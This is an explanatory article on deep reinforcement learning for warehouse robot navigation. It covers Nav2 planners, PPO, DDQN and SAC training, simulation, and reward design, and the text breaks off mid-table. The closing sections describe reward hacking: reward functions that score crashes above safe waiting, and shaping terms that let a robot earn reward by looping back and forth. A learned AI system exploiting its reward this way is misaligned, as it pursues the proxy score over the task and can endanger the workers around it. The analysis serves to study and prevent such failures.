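# Deep reinforcement learning for warehouse robot navigation and obstacle avoidance: failure modes and safety

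## Warehouse robots and the part of navigation that is learned

An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) is a driverless vehicle that chooses its own path around obstacles instead of following a fixed track. Warehouses use AMRs to carry totes, shelves and pallets across floors where people also work. AMRs usually navigate with a map and explicit rules. Over the past decade, researchers have also tried deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns part of the driving by trial and error, mostly in simulation. A network that drives well in the simulator can still steer a loaded vehicle into a rack or a person, and how it fails depends a good deal on which part of the navigation system it has taken over.

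Keith and La (2024), in *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment*, describe the routine that these vehicles joined. Goods arrive by truck, workers put them on shelves, and pickers then walk the aisles with a list of orders. Much of the waste comes from walking. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) can meet the picker at the shelf and carry the item away, leaving the picker with the grasping, which is better suited to human hands. This saves steps, but it also means that vehicles and pedestrians share the aisles all day.

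Tall racks line warehouse aisles and block the view at every crossing, and pallets stand wherever someone last left them. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that people, forklifts and stock are always moving in a busy distribution centre. The commercial robots that Keith and La list carry loads from 36 kg to 1,500 kg at 1.5 to 2 metres per second, roughly a brisk walk or a little faster. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns that a mobile robot could drive into a worker. Exposure to this hazard is growing. According to the International Federation of Robotics release *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026), transport and logistics robots made up nearly half of the almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, though not all of these transport robots went to warehouses.

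### Fixed tracks and free paths

Factories and warehouses had driverless vehicles long before AMRs. The older type, the automated guided vehicle (AGV), follows a set path. According to DHL's *Autonomous Mobile Robots (AMRs)*, this path may be physical or digital, so a vehicle on a floor with no magnetic strip may still be an AGV. If a pallet blocks the way, an AGV stops until somebody moves it and then continues along the same line, whereas an AMR computes another route. In IFR's *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, Carole Franklin of the Robotic Industries Association gives the example of a robot in a Swiss factory that re-routes itself around an unexpected stack of pallets and stops when an employee comes near. According to The Robot Report's summary, R15.08, the American safety standard for these machines, also defines them by their ability to plan and adjust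 a path, regardless of size, payload or method of localisation.

A safety engineer can walk an AGV's whole path and inspect every pinch point, but an AMR chooses its own route and may turn up anywhere on the open floor, including places where nobody expected it to detour.

### How a robot without learning gets to its goal

Nav2, an open-source package for the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), is a good example of the conventional arrangement. Its maintainers divide the work between a global planner, which finds a route, and a local planner, which follows it and avoids obstacles along the way (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023, *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*).

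Before either can run, the robot must estimate its own position. Many AMRs use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map from features of the building and maintains a probability distribution over the robot's possible positions. The main sensor is usually lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. Some lidar systems rely on reflective markers around the warehouse, and Keith and La note that damage to the markers can make the position estimate inaccurate. Nav2 offers adaptive Monte Carlo localisation, which *A ROS 2-based Navigation and Simulation Stack for the Robotino* (2024) places before the planning components. This method keeps many guesses about the robot's position and favours those that best match the latest scan.

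The global planner works on a cost map, a grid of cells that are typically 5 cm square, each holding a number from 0 to 255. A laser reading marks the cell where the beam ended as occupied (254) and the cells along the beam as free. Cells that neither the scan nor a stored map accounts for stay unknown (255). Around each obstacle the software then spreads a cost that fades with distance:

cost = 253 × e^(−ω(d − r))

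Here d is the distance to the obstacle, r is the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the robot's outline, and ω sets how fast the cost falls with distance. With ω at 3 per metre, half a metre of clearance beyond r reduces the cost from 253 to about 56. A search algorithm finds the chain of cells to the goal with the lowest total cost, which in practice is a short route that stays clear of the racks. The search is quick: Macenski and colleagues timed five planners on 1,000 random routes of about 50 m through a cluttered 10,000 m² map, and average planning times ranged from 39 to 94 milliseconds.

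The local planner turns the route into speed commands many times a second. A long-serving method is the dynamic window approach. It takes the forward and turning speeds that the motors can reach in the next moment, samples a few dozen pairs, projects each pair forward as an arc across the floor, and scores the arcs:

score = α × heading + β × dist + γ × vel

The three terms measure progress towards the goal, distance to the nearest obstacle on the arc, and speed. Engineers set the weights α, β and γ by hand. The best-scoring pair goes to the motor controller, which turns it into wheel speeds.

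A certified stop works independently of this chain. Its safety-rated sensor and brake circuit halts the robot when something enters a set zone, whatever speed the navigation software commands. One scanner in Keith and La's review sweeps 270 degrees and responds in 67 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 cm in that time, before it starts braking. *Safe-ROS* (2025) applies the same separation in software, with an ordinary navigation program driving a simulated robot and a separate, formally verified function stopping it near obstacles. Such a stop can keep a navigation fault from causing an injury, but it doesn't help a robot that has frozen in a busy aisle.

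### Where a network can go in

Designers can add a network at almost any stage of this chain. The smallest change is to keep the planner and let the network choose its settings. The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a system in which reinforcement learning tunes the dynamic window's scoring weights and how far ahead it projects each arc, based on the robot's pose, the goal and nearby obstacles. In *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Planner Parameter Tuning* (2025), a network also picks the settings and the local planner still produces the trajectory, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning then corrects the speed, using lidar data, the robot's state and the planned trajectory. *Adaptive Dynamics Planning for Robot Navigation* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses learning to adjust how faithfully the planner models the robot's dynamics,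 which trades realism against computing time.

In designs like these, a classical planner still checks its planned motion against obstacles, but this protection is limited. The settings the network controls can include the minimum safety distance and the maximum speed, and a learned controller that corrects the speed does so after the planner's check. The 2026 survey warns that poorly chosen settings may leave the planner unsafe, or so cautious that the robot hardly moves.

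A network can also propose an intermediate goal for a controller, as in the design described in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026). A model predictive controller then computes the commands to reach that goal by repeatedly optimising a short stretch of future motion under explicit constraints. The intermediate goal is meant to keep the controller out of deadlocks that it cannot foresee over its short horizon.

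Other researchers drop the local planner and train a network to map range readings directly to motion commands. Shen and colleagues list several such systems, some of them for teams of robots. These systems have no explicit collision check unless someone adds one. The University of Leoben's *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Warehouses* also does without the map. Its network learned from scratch to drive to a goal in a warehouse, with actions such as wheel-speed commands, and the project compared lidar with camera and depth images as input.

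A planner can also learn from examples produced by classical software, rather than by trial and error. The warehouse experiment in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026) used 10,000 trajectories that Nav2 generated on a simulated 25 by 20 m floor with shelving, pallets and crates.

### The learning problem

Reinforcement learning (RL) breaks driving into steps. At each step the software assembles an observation: the latest range readings, the direction of the goal, the robot's own speed. The policy, here a neural network, turns the observation into an action, usually a speed command. During training the simulator then returns a reward, a number that is positive for progress, say, and negative for a collision. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start to arrival, collision or a time limit. The training algorithm adjusts the network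 so that episodes collect, on average, as much as possible of this sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step. The discount factor γ (unrelated to the scoring weight above) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Its effect depends on how often the robot acts. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a collision ten seconds away counts for about 22% of its full penalty if the robot issues 15 commands a second, because it is 150 steps ahead. If the robot issues one command a second, the same collision is 10 steps ahead and counts for about 90%. Two teams that used the same discount factor may therefore have trained their robots to look ahead by very different lengths of time.

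Engineers usually use the reward only during training. They then freeze the network and load it onto the robot, where it converts observations into commands.

### One decision

Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, trained robots that collect finished parts from machines and take them to a drop-off area, a task much like warehouse transport. The decision below follows the structure in their paper, with readings invented for illustration.

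One of these robots is carrying a part to a drop-off area 6 m ahead and 2 m to the left, and a pallet stands 1.5 m in front of the robot. The software thins out the lidar scan, caps every reading at the scanner's maximum range and divides by that maximum. If the maximum is 10 m, the pallet enters the network as 0.15, a wall 8 m to the left as 0.8, and open floor beyond the scanner's range as 1. The network also receives the robot's position, heading and speed, whether it is carrying a part, the relative positions of the machines and the drop-off area, and the relative positions and speeds of the other robots. The network's layers multiply and add these numbers to produce a forward speed and a sideways speed, since this base can slide sideways. In this example, the speeds might be 0.25 m/s forward and 0.30 m/s to the left.

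That is the entire decision, and it contains no route. Abdalwhab and colleagues found that their policy was sensitive to how often it updates the command. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) includes an obstacle-avoidance policy that runs 15 times a second with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, which limits travel to about 3 cm per step. At that rate, the robot in the example moves 2.6 cm before the next scan arrives and the calculation starts again. The detour around the pallet emerges over a few hundred such steps. If it goes wrong, an engineer has no stored plan to read, only a long list of speeds.

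Other experiments leave much more time between decisions. The small TurtleBot3 robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with anticipatory reward in LSTM for Collision Avoidance* (2025) choose an action once a second and move at 0.25 metres per second. They can therefore travel 25 cm between decisions, slightly more than the 22.5 cm at which their training counts an obstacle as detected.

### The worker behind the rack

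The state is the full situation on the floor, including the position and velocity of every person, vehicle and box. The policy receives only the observation. When the observation leaves out something that matters, the problem is partially observable. The Leoben project lists partial observability among the main challenges of navigating a warehouse.

Suppose a robot drives at 1.5 metres per second towards a crossing 3 metres ahead. A worker hidden behind a full rack walks down the cross aisle at the same speed, also 3 metres from the crossing, so they will meet in two seconds. Every laser beam in the worker's direction ends at the rack, so the scan is identical to the one the robot would record if the cross aisle were empty. A policy that acts only on the current scan gives the same command in both cases, so training cannot make it brake for this worker and also drive on when nobody is there.

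Training can produce a compromise speed for blind crossings, which depends on how often simulated workers stepped out from behind racks and how heavily the reward penalized collisions. If workers rarely stepped out, approaching fast earned more reward, so the network learned to do that. Giving the network a memory of earlier scans helps only if the lidar detected the worker before the rack blocked its view.

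A classical planner has the same blind spot here, but its caution takes the form of a rule an engineer can read. Nav2's regulated pure pursuit controller slows the robot on tight curves and, within a set distance of an obstacle, scales its speed in proportion to the remaining distance. Macenski and colleagues give sharp blind turns into aisles as the reason. A robot going straight over the crossing still slows only if a rack is close enough to trigger the rule, but an engineer can find that flaw by reading two formulas.

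The choice of input can also leave out information about obstacles. The TurtleBot3 policy receives the positions and headings of the two robots in the experiment, but its lidar input is only the smallest distance in each of three zones across the front of the robot, from 70 degrees left to 70 degrees right. A post at a given distance produces the same input at either edge of a zone, and a post behind the robot does not register.

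### What developers hope to gain

Much of the appeal of learned navigation is that it needs less tuning. The dynamic window method in Nav2 has many settings that affect one another, and Macenski and colleagues concede that poor values produce very bad driving. One fixed set of values also has to work in both tight aisles and open loading bays, a problem that *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Planner Parameter Tuning* tries to solve. Networks that work from raw range readings react quickly because they skip the separate software for mapping and for tracking moving objects. One network can also learn several jobs together. The robots of Abdalwhab and colleagues learned which machine to serve as well as how to get there, and delivered 21% more parts than the next-best method in simulation. That method was also learned, so the figure doesn't show an advantage over a classical planner.

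The other motive for using learned navigation is the need to move around people. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, argue that traditional methods often treat humans as static obstacles or rely on fixed models of how they move, while a learned policy can pick up patterns of interaction from experience. This criticism is fair to older methods but less so to newer ones. Nav2's model predictive path integral controller, for example, generates about a thousand slightly varied trajectories 50 times a second and blends them according to their scores. Its maintainers report that it handles moving obstacles very well and rarely gets stuck.

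Classical planners have also been in use for years. Macenski and colleagues report that dozens, perhaps hundreds, of companies and researchers have used Nav2's default route planner over a decade. Where safety comes first, some controllers follow an approved route exactly and stop if something is in the way. None of this guarantees safety. One popular local planner weighs clearance against other preferences, and with the wrong weight it will pass close to obstacles.

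The two approaches have been converging. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024), a report by the organisers of a 2024 contest for driving through very tight spaces, describes teams taking up machine learning while settling on a few common practices. Claims that one approach beats the other need care. According to the Nav2 maintainers, many users run the dynamic window planner on untuned settings and then complain about how the robot drives. A learned policy that outperforms an untuned planner may have beaten little more than the default settings.

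## How the controllers are trained

A new policy is a network with random weights, so it drives the robot at random. Training repeatedly runs the policy, scores its driving and adjusts the weights, and each round starts with a slightly better policy.

*Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026) documents one training run from beginning to end. The team, from the warehouse robot maker Idealworks and the chip company NVIDIA, trained a policy to drive the iw.hub, Idealworks' load-carrying AMR, using a single front camera.

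### Building a floor to practise on

The team began with a digital twin, a 3D copy of the company's test hall, which measures about 49 by 20 m and has racks along its north side. A program removed the loose objects and generated 16 new layouts, some with two objects on the floor and some with more than 35. It placed pallets, dollies, forklifts and other robots in groups of one to three, mostly lined up with the building as in a real staging area. It also changed the brightness and colour of the lights and switched off up to 30% of the ceiling lamps.

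The program's rules limit the situations in which the policy trains. Groups stand at least 2.3 m apart, about twice the clearance the robot needs, and the program rejects any group that would cut off more than 1% of the drivable floor. The policy therefore never trains in a blocked aisle. The floors also contain no people or moving obstacles. In the simulator, the iw.hub could fit under a dolly, so the team covered each dolly with an invisible solid block that the robot would hit if it tried to drive under.

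Each episode starts with the robot at a random free position and heading, and a goal 2 to 8 m away in a random direction. The policy receives a straight line to the goal as its route. The team ran the reinforcement learning in one of the most crowded layouts, where an obstacle blocked that line in about 28% of cases and the robot had to find its own way around it.

A simulator also needs a model of how the robot responds to a speed command. The simplest model moves the robot exactly as commanded. Abi Hana and colleagues compared it with a model that spins up simulated wheels under acceleration limits. The policy trained with the simple model learned faster, and it reached the goal without a collision or timeout more often in four of five test scenes, with the widest gap in an office (67% against 58%). The team still kept the wheel model because it behaves more like a physical robot.

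Rendering camera images takes a lot of computing, and simulating range sensors takes less. The simulator follows each beam outward from the robot until it meets an occupied cell, then returns the distance. *NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026) trained a policy for a drone and a walking robot using 144 beams (36 directions at four heights), and capped every reading at 4 m. *FlashNav* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) flattens a depth camera's measurements into a 2D laser scan, so a policy trained only on simulated range readings can run on a robot without a laser scanner.

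### Scoring one episode

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used a reward function short enough to work through by hand. Their TurtleBot3 had seven range readings spaced 30 degrees apart, plus the distance and direction of the goal. At each step it either moved 5 cm forward or turned 30 degrees left or right. Each step scored

R = 3 × (d_before − d_now) − 0.001

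where d is the distance to the goal. Arrival added 1 and a collision subtracted 1.

Suppose the goal is 1 m away, 30 degrees to the left, across open floor. The robot turns left, which brings it no closer, and scores −0.001. It then takes 20 steps forward, each worth 3 × 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.149, and the last one also earns the arrival bonus. The plain total is

−0.001 + 20 × 0.149 + 1 = 3.979

Training maximises the discounted sum of rewards, and Amir and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.99. The arrival bonus comes 20 steps after the start, so it is discounted to 0.82, and the sum for the whole episode is about 3.50.

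Discounting also gives the robot most of its incentive to hurry. One wasted step at the start lowers the return by 0.001 through the explicit penalty and by about 0.035 through the delay to all later rewards. If the robot had hit a box on its tenth forward step, the episode would still have scored about +0.5, more than the robot would get for turning on the spot.

Abi Hana and colleagues used the same reward terms on a very different scale. Their robot lost one point per step for every metre between it and the goal and gained up to two for facing the right way. Arrival added 2,000 points, and a collision subtracted 1,000. Arrival required the robot to be within 0.5 m of the goal, almost stationary, and within about six degrees of the required heading.

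### From scores to a better policy

The scores are useful only if an algorithm can work out which commands led to them. Abi Hana and colleagues used PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

1. Many copies of the robot drive with the current policy. For each speed the network outputs a centre and a spread, and the software draws the actual command at random from that range, so the robots keep trying slightly different things. In the iw.hub run, 32 robots drove for 450 steps each, or 45 simulated seconds.
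2. A second network, the critic, predicts the discounted reward still to come from each situation. Call its prediction V. The difference between what happened and what the critic predicted is δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).
3. The software adds up these differences over the following steps to get the advantage: A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + … A positive advantage means that the command turned out better than the critic expected.
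4. For each recorded command, the software divides the probability that the new policy would choose it by the probability under the old policy. This ratio starts at 1.
5. The algorithm changes the weights to raise the average of min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A), where "clip" forces the ratio into the range from 0.8 to 1.2. After several passes over the data it throws the data away and returns to step 1.

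The constants in step 3 determine how strongly a crash penalty counts against earlier actions. With the iw.hub settings, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weight on the penalty halves about every 11 steps, or roughly every second of driving. A bad turn five seconds before the impact therefore gets almost no direct penalty. The policy can learn to avoid that turn only after the critic has learned to predict a crash from the position the turn leads to.

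Step 5 gives PPO its name. Suppose braking before a crossing turned out well, with an advantage of +2, and an update makes braking 1.5 times as likely as before. The unclipped product is 1.5 × 2 = 3 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The formula takes the smaller, so raising the probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. If braking turned out badly, with an advantage of −2, the same update gives −3 and −2.4. The formula takes −3, so a change in the wrong direction is penalized in full.

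The clip removes the incentive for a large change in the policy but doesn't forbid one, because the same weights serve every situation and adjusting them for one changes the robot's behavior in others. Abi Hana and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate to keep the overall change in the policy near a target. The clip still made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the training method on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the average was 0.82 with the clip at 0.2. Without any limit it was −0.39, because on one task training left the robot much worse than random.

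### Algorithms that reuse old experience

PPO discards its data, which is a drawback when each step of experience is slow to produce. Two other families of algorithms store every step and learn from it repeatedly.

DDQN (double deep Q-network) has no separate policy. Its network estimates Q, the discounted reward to expect after each possible action, and the robot takes the action with the highest estimate. This works for a short list of actions like the TurtleBot's three, but not for a robot that can choose any speed in a range. Training pulls each estimate towards the reward received plus the best estimate at the next step:

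Q(now, action) → r + γ × max Q(next, any action)

Taking the maximum of the network's estimates tends to make the training target too high. If three actions are all worth 1.0 and the network estimates them at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the target uses 1.2 instead of 1.0, and later updates pass the error back to earlier situations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports large overestimates in some Atari games and proposes a "double" remedy, in which one set of weights picks the best action and another supplies its value. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), the remedy works only partly. An inflated estimate for a tight gap would send a warehouse robot into it.

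Soft actor-critic (SAC) combines the two approaches. Like PPO it trains a policy that outputs continuous speeds, and like DDQN it learns Q-estimates from stored experience. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, also changed what the policy maximises. At every step it collects

r + α × H

where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, and α, the temperature, sets how much that spread is worth. The bonus keeps the robot trying alternatives instead of settling early on the first route that works. A badly chosen α can ruin the result, so Haarnoja and colleagues added a rule that adjusts it automatically during training. They report similar results from run to run, which had been a weak point of earlier algorithms that reuse data.

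The choice of algorithm may matter less for a small navigation task than the literature suggests. Amir and colleagues trained their TurtleBot with DDQN, PPO and Reinforce, an older and simpler relative of PPO. All three algorithms reached a high success rate, though PPO generally did so first. They kept 780 policies, 260 from each algorithm, that had each succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes.

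### Varying the simulator and raising the difficulty

A policy can learn to rely on anything that stays constant in its simulator, including things that will differ on the physical robot. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's properties during training in the hope that the policy will handle the real floor as one more variation. The iw.hub layouts, for example, varied in lighting and object placement. Idealworks and NVIDIA also ran the recorded camera footage through Cosmos, a generative video model that makes each simulated frame look like a photograph while keeping the objects in place.

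Xu and colleagues randomised faults rather than appearances. They first trained their policy in a clean simulator, then continued training at a lower learning rate while adding the following:

- random noise on the measured distances, positions and speeds
- a 30% chance of missing each moving obstacle
- a delay of up to 0.1 seconds on the inputs and 0.04 seconds on the commands
- a speed controller that responded up to 40% more weakly or strongly than normal

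Of the faults tested individually on a policy that had never trained with them, missed obstacles lowered the success rate most, by more than 5 points. All the faults together lowered it by more than 10 points, and by more than 15 on the most crowded floors.

Training with the faults recovered part of this loss for a policy with a two-second memory, raising its overall success rate from 90.5% to 94.1%. The same extra training lowered the success rate of a policy without memory from 92.9% to 77.3%, with nearly all of the drop on floors where nothing moved. A team therefore has to test whether randomisation helps or harms its own network. Even where it helps, it covers only the kinds of variation included in training, and whether the policy will work in a new building has to be tested separately.

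A curriculum presents training scenarios in order of difficulty instead of mixing them. Xu and colleagues started with 300 fixed and 60 moving obstacles and added more in stages, up to 400 and 140. Compared with training without stages, this raised the success rate by more than one percentage point in the clean simulator and by about ten in the second phase, which included faults. But success slipped in the hardest stages, the last one of clean training and the last two with faults, so the team dropped them.

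In another experiment, *COMPASS* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a curriculum that gradually increased the share of distant goals. In a simulated warehouse with several racks, the curriculum lowered the success rate of a four-legged robot from 93.5% to 86.2% and that of one humanoid from 93.7% to 86.5%. A second humanoid's success rate rose by less than a percentage point. The researchers suspect that their policies were already competent at the start and got less practice on hard cases.

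### Starting from a planner's example

These policies were competent because their training did not start from random weights. A network that drives at random on a crowded floor rarely reaches a goal, so it learns little from the arrival bonus. A classical planner can already reach the goal, and a network can learn by copying it.

Imitation learning uses no reward. A planner drives the simulated robot while the software records each observation and the planner's command. The training algorithm then adjusts the network until its commands match the planner's. For the iw.hub, Abi Hana and colleagues recorded 240 episodes, just under four hours of driving. Their planner found the shortest path on the map with 1.1 m of clearance and followed it at a constant 1 m/s. They used the recordings to refine an existing NVIDIA network that had learned to imitate Nav2.

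A network trained to imitate a planner learns the planner's habits. This planner never braked at the goal, so the network arrived at full speed too. Imitation also gives the network no practice at recovering from mistakes, because the recordings don't cover situations off the planner's path. On two hall layouts it had not trained on, the refined network reached the goal in 69% of attempts but averaged about one collision for every three attempts.

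NVIDIA's COMPASS method uses reinforcement learning to repair these faults without discarding the copy. Liu and colleagues keep the imitating network fixed and train a second network whose output they add to the first:

command = base command + correction

The correction network starts with the base network's weights, except for a new final layer. PPO then trains it with rewards for progress and arrival and a penalty for collisions. A policy that Liu and colleagues trained with the same setup but without the base commands still performed poorly after 1,000 rounds. With the base commands, a wheeled robot's success rate in the simulated multi-rack warehouse rose from 37.9% to 91.8%, counting collisions and timeouts as failures.

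A single network trained to reproduce the outputs of the corrected policies for four different robots performed about as well as the separate policies. This training method is called distillation.

A correction works only with the base it was trained with. When Abi Hana and colleagues refined the base on their own hall, they had to train the correction again from scratch. They did this twice, once with a base trained on plain simulated images and once with a base also trained on the Cosmos versions, whose benefit showed up only on the physical robot. Each run took 440 rounds of PPO with 32 robots, or about 176 hours of simulated driving.

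At the end of training, the policy with the plain base reached the goal in 76% of finished episodes and collided in 24%. With the Cosmos images, the figures were 79% and 21%. Both results include the random variation in commands that PPO uses to explore, so the finished policy usually does somewhat better without it. Success levelled off after 300 to 400 rounds. After that, the corrections mainly added forward speed, so the robots arrived sooner but hit things about as often.

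### Training in seconds

The amount of computing needed varies widely. Xu and colleagues trained for about 200 hours on a high-end consumer graphics card, and in that time their 1,024 simulated robots gathered more than 80,000 hours of experience, or about nine years. Abi Hana and colleagues refined their networks in under an hour per stage on six professional cards, but each Cosmos clip took about 11 minutes to generate, or roughly 150 hours for all 845.

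At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues used FlashNav to train policies for four physical robots in 30 to 50 seconds each on one consumer graphics card. Training is this fast mainly because the simulator is simple. It represents the floor as a flat grid of free and occupied cells, and it doesn't render images or model wheels. Up to 1,024 robots share one copy of the grid. The simulator traces laser beams outward in blocks, stopping each beam once it hits something, and after a reset it recalculates sensor readings only for the robots that need it. Together, these two savings made it 2.8 times faster. The learning algorithm is a descendant of SAC that reuses stored experience, and the graphics card collects new experience while it is still learning from the old.

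Across five robot designs, training first reached a 100% success rate after 17 to 33 seconds on average. The success rate covers the latest 100 episodes on the training map, with collisions counted as failures. Even 100 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, and stopping at the first such run tends to select a lucky streak.

The policy was trained only on a single map with no moving obstacles. On a second map, its success rate was about 91%. In BARN, a public benchmark of very cluttered courses, it hit something in 11% of runs when it drove straight for the goal and in 6% when a classical planner supplied the route. These collisions happened even though a separate rule halved the top speed near obstacles. With the planner, its 94% success rate was the best of the ten methods compared. Wang and colleagues leave training with moving obstacles and on a wider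 range of maps to future work, although their robots did avoid pedestrians in a few demonstrations.

Fast training makes some remedies practical. At 50 seconds a run, an engineer could train more than 800 policies in twelve hours, with different maps, rewards and random starts, and keep the best. Choosing the best takes longer, because showing with 95% confidence that a policy collides on fewer than one trip in a thousand requires about 3,000 trips without a collision. A simulator can run those in minutes, but only with the obstacles someone has put into it. A physical robot, at half a minute per trip, would need 25 hours of driving for each policy.

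## What theory shows about rewards, constraints and guarantees

Analysis can reveal some failures before there is a policy to test. Training pushes a policy towards whatever collects the most reward, so if the reward function scores a crash above a safe wait, a better algorithm will only find the crash sooner. These calculations are exact, but they assume a perfect learner and a simplified warehouse floor. They can prove that a reward function rewards the wrong behaviour, or that a speed is too high for a corner. Experiments are needed to show how a particular trained network drives.

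### The price of a crash

The TurtleBot reward of Amir and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gives 3 points per metre of progress, −0.001 per step, +1 for arrival and −1 for a collision. This example ignores discounting for the moment.

One robot starts 5 m from its goal, drives straight at it and hits a box with 0.3 m to go. It gains 14.1 points for 4.7 m of progress and loses about 0.1 for its 94 steps and 1 for the crash, which leaves 13.0. A second robot advances 1 m, meets a worker in the aisle and waits by turning on the spot, because it can only drive forward or turn. It has just under 3 points and loses 0.001 points with each further step. The crash scores more than four times as much as the wait and over 80% as much as reaching the goal without a collision, which scores 15.9.

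A crash also forfeits the progress reward still to come, so the total loss depends on where it happens. A robot that crashes with 4 m left loses 14 points compared with arriving: 12 for progress, plus the arrival bonus and the crash penalty. Right beside the goal it loses only 2. A shortcut that saves 100 steps is worth 0.1 points, so taking it raises the expected reward at any crash risk below 5% beside the goal, but only below about 0.7% at 4 m. The reward therefore deters crashes least at the end of the trip, which in a warehouse is often where a picker is standing.

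The discount factor of 0.99 that Amir and colleagues used loosens the limit further. An arrival bonus that comes 100 steps later counts for 0.37 instead of 1, and the break-even crash risk beside the goal rises from 5% to about 35%.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed checks of this sort for research on self-driving cars. One check compares the reward for crashing halfway through a drive with the reward for staying parked. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could score both outcomes, seven scored the crash higher. The TurtleBot reward also fails this check, because it gives about 6.5 points for crashing halfway along a 5 m trip and none for staying put.

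A second check looks for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. If p is the share of trips that arrive, that happens when

score(parked) = p × score(arrival) + (1 − p) × score(crash halfway)

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by a rough estimate from accident statistics. A small robot does less harm than a car, so the comparison with drunk drivers doesn't carry over to warehouses, but the equation does. If staying parked should score higher once more than one trip in a thousand ends in a crash, the TurtleBot's collision penalty on the 5 m trip would have to be about 15,900 points instead of 1.

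Designers have a reason not to set the crash penalty to 15,900. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so with a penalty that large, the best it can learn is to stay still. Knox and colleagues accept this and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives tolerably or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

In *Reward Training Wheels*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) take almost the opposite view. They argue that a collision penalty helps early in training by teaching caution, but later makes the robot keep needlessly far from obstacles. Their reward for driving through tight corridors gives 20 points for arrival and deducts 2 for a collision. Ignoring the smaller terms for progress and clearance, a robot facing a narrow gap scores higher on average by trying it than by giving up, even if nine attempts in ten end in a crash. A second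 network adjusts the weights on the collision penalty and the smaller terms during training, but each weight runs from 0 to 1, so the penalty can never exceed 2 points. Adjusting the weights raised the success rate in simulation from 80.3% to 82.7%, a gain of about one standard deviation. This is a reasonable measure of success, but it leaves open how much risk the robot should accept to succeed.

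Some reward functions can also make crashing the better outcome for a stuck robot. Under the iw.hub's distance penalty, a robot stuck 5 m from its goal loses 5 points ten times a second, while a collision loses it 1,000 points once and ends the episode. Without discounting, waiting more than 20 seconds would be worse than crashing at once. The team's discount factor of 0.99 prevents this by limiting the total loss from waiting forever to 500 points, or 800 at 8 m, the longest trip in their training. If a team reused the formula for goals much more than 10 m away, an immediate crash would be the better outcome for a robot that cannot get through.

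### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

The points for progress are only a hint, since the team wants the robot to arrive. Adding such hints is called reward shaping, and researchers have known for decades that a badly designed hint can lead a system to pursue the extra reward instead of the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost none for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

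The remedy is a theorem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential Φ, a number attached to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′ the hint is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If the hint has this form, the best policy with it is also the best policy without it. The proof adds up the hints along one episode, discounting each:

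[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the one in the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. This leaves −Φ(s₀), plus a last term that disappears if Φ is zero wherever an episode ends. The hints add the same total to every route from the same start, so they cannot change which route is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that a hint of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

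The TurtleBot's progress term fits the formula, with Φ equal to −3 times the distance to the goal, only if γ is 1. Amir and colleagues trained with a γ of 0.99 but left it out of the progress term, so the robot can gain reward by moving in loops. If it moves 1 m closer to the goal and moves back 50 steps later, it collects 3 points at once and loses 3 points that discounting has shrunk to 1.8, for a net gain of about 1.2. Waiting earns no reward. Arriving from 1 m away is worth about 3.5, so a robot with a clear path still does best to finish the trip.

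A robot in a dead-end aisle may not. In this example, the goal is 3 m away on the far side of a rack, and the robot has just over 1 m of free floor in front of it. The route around the rack takes the robot 3 m further from the goal and then 6 m to it, a total of 180 steps. The scores below use a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit.

| What the robot does | Progress term as used | Progress term in the theorem's form |
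|---|---|---|
| Drives round the rack and arrives | −1.0 | 9.1 |
| Turns on the spot for ever | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Drives 1 m forward and back for ever | 1.4 | 8.9 |
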